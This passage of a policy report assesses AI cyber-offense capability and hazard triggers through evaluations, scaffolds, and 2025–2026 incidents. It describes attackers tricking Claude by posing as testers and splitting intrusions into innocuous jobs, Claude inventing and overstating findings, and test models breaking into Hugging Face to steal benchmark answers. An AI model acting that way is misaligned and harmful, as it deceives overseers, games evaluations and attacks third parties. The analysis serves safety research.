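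The absence of defenders is probably the biggest gap. AISI's ranges record detections, but nobody acts on them, so a model can scan every machine and guess passwords without being stopped, however obvious its activity is. If defenders responded, the model would have to notice what had happened and find another way in. Even a small risk of being caught adds up over a long attack. If the model had a 5% chance of being caught at each of 32 steps, a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. The recorded detections could help replace this hypothetical 5% with a real figure, but the results AISI gave Anthropic don't include them.

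This gap matters less for small firms, which may have nobody watching their alarms overnight. An attack that takes a few hours could be over before anyone arrives. AISI's conclusion about small networks with weak security therefore applies to many real organisations, though not to banks or power companies with security staff on duty all night.

"The Last Ones" tests persistence only weakly. It includes steps in which the model establishes further access, but no one tries to remove that access, and the attempt ends when the model reaches its goal. A spy who wants to read a company's email for a year needs access that survives software updates, password changes and suspicious administrators, while a ransomware gang may need access only until the encryption finishes. Completing the range is therefore better evidence that a model could carry out a ransomware attack than that it could carry out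 long-term espionage.

The ranges also do not require new attack techniques, since AISI builds them around kinds of weakness that are common in real networks. The results are therefore relevant to only some triggers. A model that completes "The Last Ones" comes close to Google DeepMind's old autonomy level, which concerned opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. It has not shown the "novel offensive capability development" in Anthropic's Tier 2, or the novel strategies against hardened targets in OpenAI's Critical condition.

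OpenAI's own tests of Astra, by contrast, involve new flaws and hardened targets, but only one target at a time. OpenAI uses "end-to-end" for an exploit that gave Astra greater privileges on a single operating system. In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit, against a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. So Astra can pursue one difficult goal for more than a day without direction, but it isn't yet known whether it can do so while moving through a changing network.

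### CyScenarioBench and simulated defenders

Irregular's CyScenarioBench more closely resembles a defended organisation. Its simulated networks include monitoring that responds to the attacker and employees who vary in how careful they are about security. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds each one from scratch and keeps it private, so models can't have seen the solutions in training.

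The benchmark has three levels. Tasks test a single ability, such as adjusting attack code. Paths combine several steps along one branch of a possible attack. Campaigns simulate a full attack, including uncertainty and setbacks. The longer scenarios are meant to expose mistakes that short tests can't, such as losing track of earlier findings, choosing the wrong branch, or continuing with a plan that has stopped working.

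Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved nine of ten long scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved six and averaged 27%. Astra also succeeded more often on the scenarios it could solve. If every scenario counts equally, it succeeded in about 66% of attempts on its nine, compared with about 45% for Sol on its six.

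Anthropic tested its own models on nine of the benchmark's challenges. The average scores were 3.3% for Sonnet 5, 24.4% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. Astra's 59% comes from a different set of scenarios, so we can't conclude from it that Astra is better than Mythos 5.

Of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 is well ahead of Opus 5 on CyScenarioBench, but Opus 5 completed slightly more attempts on "The Last Ones". That could be chance, or because AISI tested early versions. It could also mean that CyScenarioBench tests something that AISI's ranges don't, such as recovering when a defence blocks the obvious route. If so, a developer that relied only on "The Last Ones" might miss a difference in how dangerous the two models are.

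It isn't clear how strongly the defenders in CyScenarioBench resist attacks. The published scores don't show how often the monitoring caught a model, or whether a model could set off alarms and still pass. Astra's success rate on the long scenarios was more than twice Sol's, but the two models scored almost the same on Irregular's separate evasion challenges, at 52% and 51%. Either the long scenarios don't demand much stealth, or Astra is good at finding routes that don't need it. In both cases, the results don't show that Astra could stay hidden from a competent security team.

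Another Irregular benchmark, FrontierCyber, uses real, current software and hardware instead of systems with planted weaknesses. The model gets an objective but no guarantee that a flaw exists. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is a much more realistic test of breaking into a system, but it doesn't test what an attacker does after getting in.

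None of these tests combines a whole network, weaknesses that nobody planted, and people who respond to an intruder. Only real intrusions have done so. AISI wrote in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. "Doing Life" moves towards this, but its defences are fixed. In its posts up to late November, AISI has not announced a range in which defenders respond.

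### How fast is the length of cyber tasks growing?

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the isolated cyber tasks a model can do, measured as the time a human expert needs. Experts did a little over a third of the tasks against the clock, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest. From a model's successes and failures, AISI works out its time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes.

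In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The trend before those two models seems fairly solid. Leaving out any single model changes the doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate measurements of software engineering tasks, so the fast pace isn't limited to AISI's own tests.

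The current horizon is much less certain, because the tests have become too short. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that limit partly because models succeed so often without it that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but results under it understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

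A time horizon doesn't reliably forecast when models will be able to complete whole attacks, because it is based entirely on isolated tasks. AISI has too few ranges to include them. Going by the horizon alone, a model that can do 12-hour tasks should be less than one doubling away from a 20-hour attack. But connected work on a network evidently differs from isolated tasks in more than length. Mythos Preview never failed the tasks that take a human 8 to 12 hours, yet even its newer version failed four out of ten attempts at the 20-hour range, with 40 times as many tokens available.

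A trigger based on task length would probably be met before one based on completing a defended cyber range (a simulated network). METR's example tier for autonomous attacks includes solving eight-hour challenges half the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both easily met that condition on AISI's six longest tasks, at a time when no model had completed a range with even basic defences. The earlier trigger may be an advantage, since developers need time to prepare safeguards, but meeting it would not show that a model can carry out a whole attack.

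In July, AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap also holds on cyber ranges, a downloadable model would match Mythos Preview's first completions of "The Last Ones" between August and November 2026. But the gap could be wider for long attacks than for short tasks. A joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability.

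## How much depends on the tools and software around the model?

In 2025, researchers had the same AI model attack 40 simulated company networks with two different sets of software. The model reached its goal in 3 networks with one set and in 37 with the other. Gaps that large may be getting rarer as models improve, but the computing power a test allows is starting to matter more. A rating of a model's hacking ability therefore depends partly on the test set-up, and attackers can build a better set-up than the one tested.

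### What a scaffold adds

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It can write a command to scan the freight company's network, but it can't run the command or see the result. A scaffold's most basic job is to give the model tools, run the commands it writes and return the output.

The other parts of a scaffold compensate for weaknesses that appear in long tasks. A model can process only so much text at once, and it tends to lose track of its plan when most of that text is clutter, so scaffolds summarise earlier work or store findings in a separate memory. Models also drift into side tasks, so a planning step has them set a goal before they run commands. Subagents are extra copies of the model that each start fresh on one narrow task. Several can work at once, and the main model doesn't have to process the details of their work. Models often proceed as if they had succeeded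 when they haven't, which a scaffold can catch by checking, for example, whether an exploit gave access to the machine. Because a model can fail at a task once and succeed the next time, a scaffold can also have it try again.

The software around the model varies widely between agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, reports that one agent offers the model no tools while another offers 35. Agents also differ in whether they keep the full history of the job or condense it, and in whether a person or the model decides what happens next. A model that works well when a person picks out the relevant files may struggle when it has to find them itself.

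### Same model, different software

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, reports the experiment on the 40 networks. The researchers first studied why existing hacking agents failed. In the best of these agents, the model typed its own commands, following instructions written with an expert's help. Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of its commands were irrelevant to the goal, and many of the relevant ones contained mistakes. Another agent found the web servers it needed, tried three unrelated exploits and gave up. A third often tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own computer.

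In Incalmo, the model chooses among a few broad tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying out data, and conventional programs carry them out using existing exploits for known flaws. Other programs keep a record of the network and suggest possible routes through it, so the model doesn't have to keep track of everything itself.

The 40 networks had 22 to 50 machines each. The team designed ten by hand, drawing on real attacks and earlier research, and generated the other 30 automatically. Claude Sonnet 4 had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network. A network counted as a success if the model captured at least one important machine or set of data in any attempt, which is a generous standard. Incalmo succeeded in 37 networks, including 28 where it succeeded on all five attempts. It captured everything of value in only nine. Successful attacks took 12 to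 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

The team then removed parts of Incalmo and tested ten different models on the ten hand-designed networks.

| Version of Incalmo | Networks successfully attacked, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6–9, depending on the model |
| Model can't consult the network record or route finder | 1–5 fewer |
| No broad tasks, only low-level actions | 0 for every model |

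Even small models did well with the complete version. But when Singer and colleagues replaced the conventional programs with Claude Sonnet 3.5, so that the model had to carry out the tasks as well as plan them, it failed on all three networks they tried. It succeeded on all three when they replaced only the program for moving between machines.

So Incalmo supplied execution skills the models lacked, as well as bringing out skills they already had. The models did the planning, and even cheap ones did it well enough. The networks had no defenders and contained only known types of weakness, so the experiment doesn't show that Incalmo could have got past a security team or found a zero-day.

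*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports a later comparison from a real penetration test, in which an organisation lets testers attack its systems. GPT-5 outperformed half of the human participants when it ran in a scaffold called ARTEMIS, but only two of them when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. In a third scaffold, CyAgent, it came last. These differences are large, but we can't tell from one penetration test how much of them was luck.

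### How much computing power should a test allow?

The scaffold also enforces the limit on how many tokens a model may use. Until late 2025, this limit rarely affected results much, because models got stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with the models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers normally allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

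In these tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Higher scores therefore get more expensive, but they are still affordable for an attacker. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense is a bigger problem for testers, who have to run many tasks many times.

Token budgets matter most for whole attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens a model needs rise with the time the task would take a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed AISI's range "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished it six times out of ten with up to 100 million, but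 a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have given it zero, the same score as a model with no chance of finishing.

Stopping a test early can make a model appear to fall well short of a whole-operation trigger that it actually meets. Tests of single skills are less prone to this error because they are shorter, though difficult exploit-writing tasks can also take many hours.

The token limit also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes a person only 12 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

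Even 100 million tokens may be too few. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, three of the five models tested on "The Last Ones" were still improving when they reached that limit. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further. Mythos Preview had also levelled off, at a high average that fell short of full completion. AISI nonetheless expects larger token budgets to help on this range, especially with recent models. On AISI's isolated hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

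Defensive work seems to benefit less from extra spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared hacking puzzles with an investigation of security logs. On the puzzles, extra spending let the model explore more and gave it more chances to recover from mistakes, but on the logs it often led to further searches after the model had already missed the crucial clue. AISI suspects that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work. If so, attackers have an advantage, because a failed exploit is usually easy to notice and a missed clue is not.

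### Joining the skills into one system

The largest public test of combining individual skills into a full pipeline was defensive. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that automatically find and repair flaws in open-source software. The seven finalists, out of 42 entrants, had to run their systems for about 143 hours without human help.

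Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25 in *SoK*, a later analysis of the competition's records.

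Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Models were especially useful when the input had to follow a complicated format, or when the system knew which code had recently changed. After finding a crash, a system looked for the cause, wrote a patch, rebuilt the program and checked that the crash was gone. It also had to recognise when two crashes came from the same flaw.

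Zhang and colleagues found that reliability explained most of the difference in scores. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept working through all seven phases. The performance of the second- and third-placed systems dropped partway through, probably after a project whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team lost most of its patching points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches.

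The researchers also tested simple techniques separately under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws, and a basic patching agent, given the crashes, correctly repaired 31. They estimate that a system that reliably applied such techniques would have finished in the top three. Several finalists had better techniques but lost the benefit when they combined them.

Combining skills can also lower a model's result even when it can do each step. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) requires models to find a flaw and then patch it. Claude Opus 4.5 was better at patching than GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, but it scored below both on the whole task because it found fewer flaws.

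Testing skills separately would therefore have overstated what most of the finalists could do in one unattended run. This is only limited reassurance about attacks, because a competent programmer can fix problems like a full disk or a submission bug before the next attempt.

### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

A year later, the specialised systems from DARPA's competition did worse than general coding agents on the 213 patching tasks in *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026). A patch counted only if it stopped a range of related crashes and left the program's normal behaviour unchanged. Buttercup and RoboDuck placed second and third in the competition.

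| Scaffold | Solved with GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 59.2% | – |
| Claude Code | – | 56.8% |
| OpenHands | 58.2% | 47.9% |
| Buttercup | 42.7% | – |
| RoboDuck | 29.6% | – |

Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system, solved 48.4% using both models and up to four times the budget. Shen and colleagues attribute part of this to features designed for weaker models. For instance, one component allows a patch to change only one function. Such rules once made up for poor planning, but they now stop a strong model from exploring the code freely. Team Atlanta later concluded that the choice of model matters more than the framework.

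Larger budgets eliminated few of the failures. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 59.2% to 61.5% when the limit per task rose from $5 to $15, but didn't improve further at higher limits.

Attacks show signs of the same change. Sonnet 4 needed Incalmo to attack most of the Carnegie Mellon networks, but Sonnet 4.5 completed a simulation of the Equifax breach with only standard tools. The best models now often finish "The Last Ones" in AISI's simple scaffold. Retries may also matter less. On five benchmarks outside hacking, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models gained less from splitting a fixed budget across separate attempts.

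But the trend isn't uniform. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that the scaffold would matter less to stronger models, then tested five models in three scaffolds on general research questions. On the harder questions, however, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds. A design with several cooperating agents helped Anthropic's models but not those from Google or OpenAI. On PatchBench, Opus 4.8 did almost nine percentage points better in Claude Code than in OpenHands, while GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in Codex and OpenHands.

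The counterargument is probably right about scaffolds that do a model's planning for it. It is weaker for tools, because even the best model needs them, and it fails for computing power, because newer models use it better than older ones. Stronger models can also help build scaffolds. AI wrote over 90% of the code for the system that came fourth in DARPA's competition, so an attacker with a capable model may not need a skilled programmer to build software around it.

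### Should developers rate the model or the whole system?

Suppose a developer had tested Sonnet 4 with ordinary tools and concluded that it could rarely complete an attack on a weakly defended network. That would have been correct until Singer and colleagues released Incalmo, which is about 8,000 lines of code and free to download. A developer that retests only when it has a new model would miss the change, because the model stayed the same.

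One answer is to rate the model with the best scaffold known. This comes closest to what a competent attacker could do, but no scaffold is best at everything. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) compared four designs on flaws from DARPA's competition and found that none was best overall. General coding agents handled a wider range of flaws, while specialised ones were more efficient. The choice of scaffold can also change which model looks better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked across different scaffolds, with estimates from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. It recommends testing a model in several scaffolds to judge the model itself.

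A very good scaffold can also make the rating uninformative. All ten models succeeded on most of the hand-designed networks with Incalmo, so a trigger for completing attacks on easy targets would have applied to nearly all of them, including small, cheap ones. To measure how much a new model adds, the developer would need to run an older, freely available model in the same scaffold and compare the results. If the new model adds little, restricting it would protect few companies.

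Alternatively, a developer could test with an ordinary scaffold and set the threshold lower, leaving a safety margin for improvements that others might make. Google's alert threshold works in a similar way. Adding a margin takes little extra work, but nobody knows how large it should be. Switching between Codex and OpenHands changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by one percentage point, while changing the scaffold in the Carnegie Mellon experiment raised Sonnet 4's successes twelvefold. A margin also works only with a score that rises gradually. If a model completes none of ten attacks, a margin can't be applied to its score, so the developer would have to measure partial progress, such as the number of steps completed.

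The remaining option is to rate the deployed system, meaning the model together with the tools, budget and safeguards that customers get. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* shows how to specify much of this by fixing the starting access, tools, information and budget for each test, so that different models face the same conditions. Such a rating fairly describes what users can do with a product if the developer controls its scaffold. But many customers connect their own software to a model through the developer's servers, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can build whatever they like around it. By 2025, at least one group of spies had built its own scaffold around Claude.

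Rating the deployed system also can't show whether a model needs safeguards, because the test runs with the safeguards switched on.

For the trigger, testing in several strong scaffolds is the best of these options, provided the token budget is large enough that more tokens no longer help. AISI is working on a way to identify that point. The rating should state the scaffolds and the budget, and the developer should repeat the test when someone publishes a clearly better scaffold. A developer that plans to publish the weights can't add restrictions later, so it has to allow for future scaffolds before release.

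## What did the 2025 espionage campaign and later incidents show?

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of spies had built a scaffold around Claude Code, its coding agent, and was using it to break into companies and government agencies. Claude did most of the work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data. But the campaign probably wouldn't have met a trigger based on zero-day exploits, and certainly not one based on attacks without human direction. Some intrusions in 2026 came much closer to meeting both, including one that no human attacker had started.

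### Who did what?

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributes the campaign to a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which the company believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

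The group's software broke each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators pretended to work for a security firm testing defences. As Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains, each job looked like ordinary security work, and only the sequence showed that an intrusion was under way.

| Phase | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
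| Choosing targets | Very little | Built the framework, picked the targets and tricked Claude into taking part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and catalogued services at several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, then used it to get in | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Stealing credentials and moving through the network | Extracted passwords and certificates and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
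| Collecting data | Searched databases, created a backdoor account and sorted data by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In its other example, a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

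Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary with the same title, it puts human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The 80–90% figure is a rough judgement based on the pace and volume of Claude's activity, and it isn't clear whether it measures time, actions or effort. In the two examples, people's share of the working time was probably closer to 5% than 20%, but those examples leave out choosing targets and setting up.

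The group mostly used ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. People had to check its results, which Irregular says slowed the campaign.

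When the operators stepped in, they were therefore both approving risky steps and catching Claude's mistakes. A more reckless group could have skipped the approval, but the attack may have needed someone to catch the mistakes. Only the mistakes are evidence of what Claude couldn't do alone. Because the operators did both at the same points, we can't tell how far Claude would have got if they had let it run.

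### What did the critics dispute?

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that help other organisations recognise the same attacker. He also said the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing tools could detect them.

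Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps those organisations, but the public still has to rely on Anthropic's account for most of the story. A day after publishing its summary, Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The real figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

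Critics doubted the autonomy figure most. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders didn't know how often people had intervened, or which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users couldn't get the same results. Tentler partly misread the figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. A model can do 90% of the work and still fail often, as Claude did. The attackers' scaffold could also explain some of the difference, since a scaffold can make the same model far more successful, as Incalmo did.

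Klein conceded much of the point about autonomy, saying the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". People had built the framework, which he called the hardest part of the system. An operator then entered a target and clicked a button. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. On this account, the critics and Anthropic disagreed more about emphasis than about what had happened.

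Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer could watch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Klein's evidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state included overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, and activity that kept to office hours and stopped at weekends. For hazard triggers, the attribution matters less than the division of labour.

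Beaumont was right that the techniques weren't new, but this is hardly reassuring, because other groups can copy an attack built from free tools more easily than one that depends on a rare exploit. The low success rate isn't very reassuring either, because a group that can attack thirty organisations at once can fail at most of them and still breach a few.

### Which triggers would the campaign have met?

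| Trigger | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and exploits zero-days | Not shown | Anthropic reports no zero-day |
| Automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Probably met | Claude found flaws and wrote exploits, and people only approved their use |
| Whole operation, person directing | Met | Claude worked through every stage, from reconnaissance to data theft |
| Whole operation, no person | Not met | People made several decisions in each attack |
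| Tenfold cut in the cost of an attack | Borderline | People still did 10–20% of the work |

The zero-day result is uncertain. One flaw that Claude exploited let an attacker trick a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf. It would count as a zero-day under the broad definition if it was in the victim's own software and the victim didn't know about it, but Anthropic doesn't say whether that was the case.

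The last row uses Google DeepMind's uplift threshold from February 2025. If people did 10–20% of the work, the labour needed for each attack fell by a factor of five to ten. This estimate excludes the cost of the model and of building the framework, so the true saving was smaller.

A trigger that misses this campaign hasn't necessarily failed, because developers write triggers to prevent severe harm and Anthropic gives no estimate of the damage from a handful of data thefts. The case does show that attackers can use AI to get into major companies and government agencies without full autonomy or any known zero-day. The problem for a component trigger is that attackers may be short of skilled labour in general, and exploit writing may be only a small part of that. A whole-operation trigger requires that no human helps, but a state can easily spare someone for twenty minutes to approve a theft,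 so the need for that person is hardly a safeguard.

The campaign was unusual because GTG-1002's framework joined its techniques into one operation. Counting skills would not have shown this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the campaign with other malicious accounts that Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30.

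### Criminals and spies in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted GTG-1002's method. Attackers no longer had to build their own framework, because anyone could download a similar one, such as PentAGI.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to leak it, were especially fast. One started with a single stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Most of the group's intrusions began with stolen or exposed credentials, so a trigger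 based on the ability to find software flaws would have missed most of the danger.

A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, automated its evasion of security software. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and kept rebuilding it until the products no longer did. Tests suggest models are fairly weak at evasion, but an attacker who can keep revising a program before using it doesn't need a model that succeeds on the first try. People still chose each target. The group's thefts included more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

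Two other cases relied more on new flaws. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates set up what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Claude took apart the software of network appliances, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also tried to exploit the same kinds of appliance at several governments, but it isn't clear that the thefts Anthropic describes used the new flaws.

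In the other case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs many websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. In all, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties, media organisations and think tanks.

Anthropic draws two conclusions that count against strict triggers based on either a single hacking skill or complete autonomy. It argues that AI adds more risk across the whole attack than in exploit writing alone. It also observes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so less human involvement doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

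This evidence has a large gap, though, because Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which are its best at writing exploits. The cases therefore show how attackers behave with weaker models. Criminals with unrestricted access to Mythos 5 might rely much more on new flaws, because finding them would take much less work.

Anthropic also selected these cases as the most notable. Guru and colleagues examined a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network. So most of these attackers used AI for particular tasks and presumably did the rest themselves, which is what a component trigger is designed for.

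A case Google reported in May 2026 shows the value and limits of a single hacking skill. Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop, the first such case it had identified. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. According to Techzine, the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, but worked only if the attacker already had a valid username and password.

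Reports outside these investigations describe attackers with little skill or money. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a beginner who breached 14 companies while AI agents did the routine work, but who also left serious security holes in the operation. According to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026), a hacker allegedly used AI agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000. In The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the attackers divided the work among dozens of agents.

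CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that AI has so far made familiar attacks faster and more numerous but hasn't introduced new methods. Anthropic agrees that none of its 2026 cases depended on an entirely new technique. If this continues, a trigger that requires a "novel" strategy could remain unmet even if the number of victims rises sharply.

### Attacks that nobody was steering

Three organisations have each announced a different "first". Anthropic called GTG-1002 the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, called a July 2026 intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. In November, Google announced what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from end to end. All three claims can be true because they allow for different amounts of human involvement and different kinds of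 attacker.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system that Google's analysts named exploit_agent. It monitors widely used software for patches, compares the old and new code to find the flaw, then writes an exploit and launches it automatically. The attackers also had scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing hidden programs on web servers to accept commands. Data on their server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

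These were N-day attacks, so exploit_agent wouldn't meet a zero-day trigger, but it would probably meet one for automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It's harder to judge whether it completed a whole operation. Google's analysts say that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, but they also describe the milestone more narrowly, as fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". That establishes that the system could break in alone, but not that AI decided which data to steal or what to do with it.

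The system also combined commercial models with models running on the attackers' own machines. A hazard trigger applies to one model at a time, so each model might fall below the threshold even if the combined system exceeds it.

Other attackers seem to find it harder to write exploits automatically. After the maintainers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google judged that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent designed to carry out a full attack without human intervention, but the design isn't evidence that the agent can succeed.

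The July intrusion began as a test of a single skill. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and left off the filters it uses for customers. Nobody asked the models to attack a company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that ExploitGym's tasks require only exploits for known flaws.

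According to OpenAI (2026), the models gained access to the internet, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production systems to get them. They used stolen credentials and zero-days to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and obtained test solutions from its database.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes most of the stages of an ordinary attack. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one machine, gained greater control of it, collected cloud credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They controlled the operation through public web services, switching repeatedly between them. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

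Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems and also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) concludes that no human directed the attack. Hugging Face couldn't have known this from the traces alone. When it published its disclosure, it hadn't identified the model and wrote as if an outside attacker were responsible. A legal definition that depends on whether a person supervised an attack, like the one in SB 53, may therefore be hard to apply until someone finds out who was running the model.

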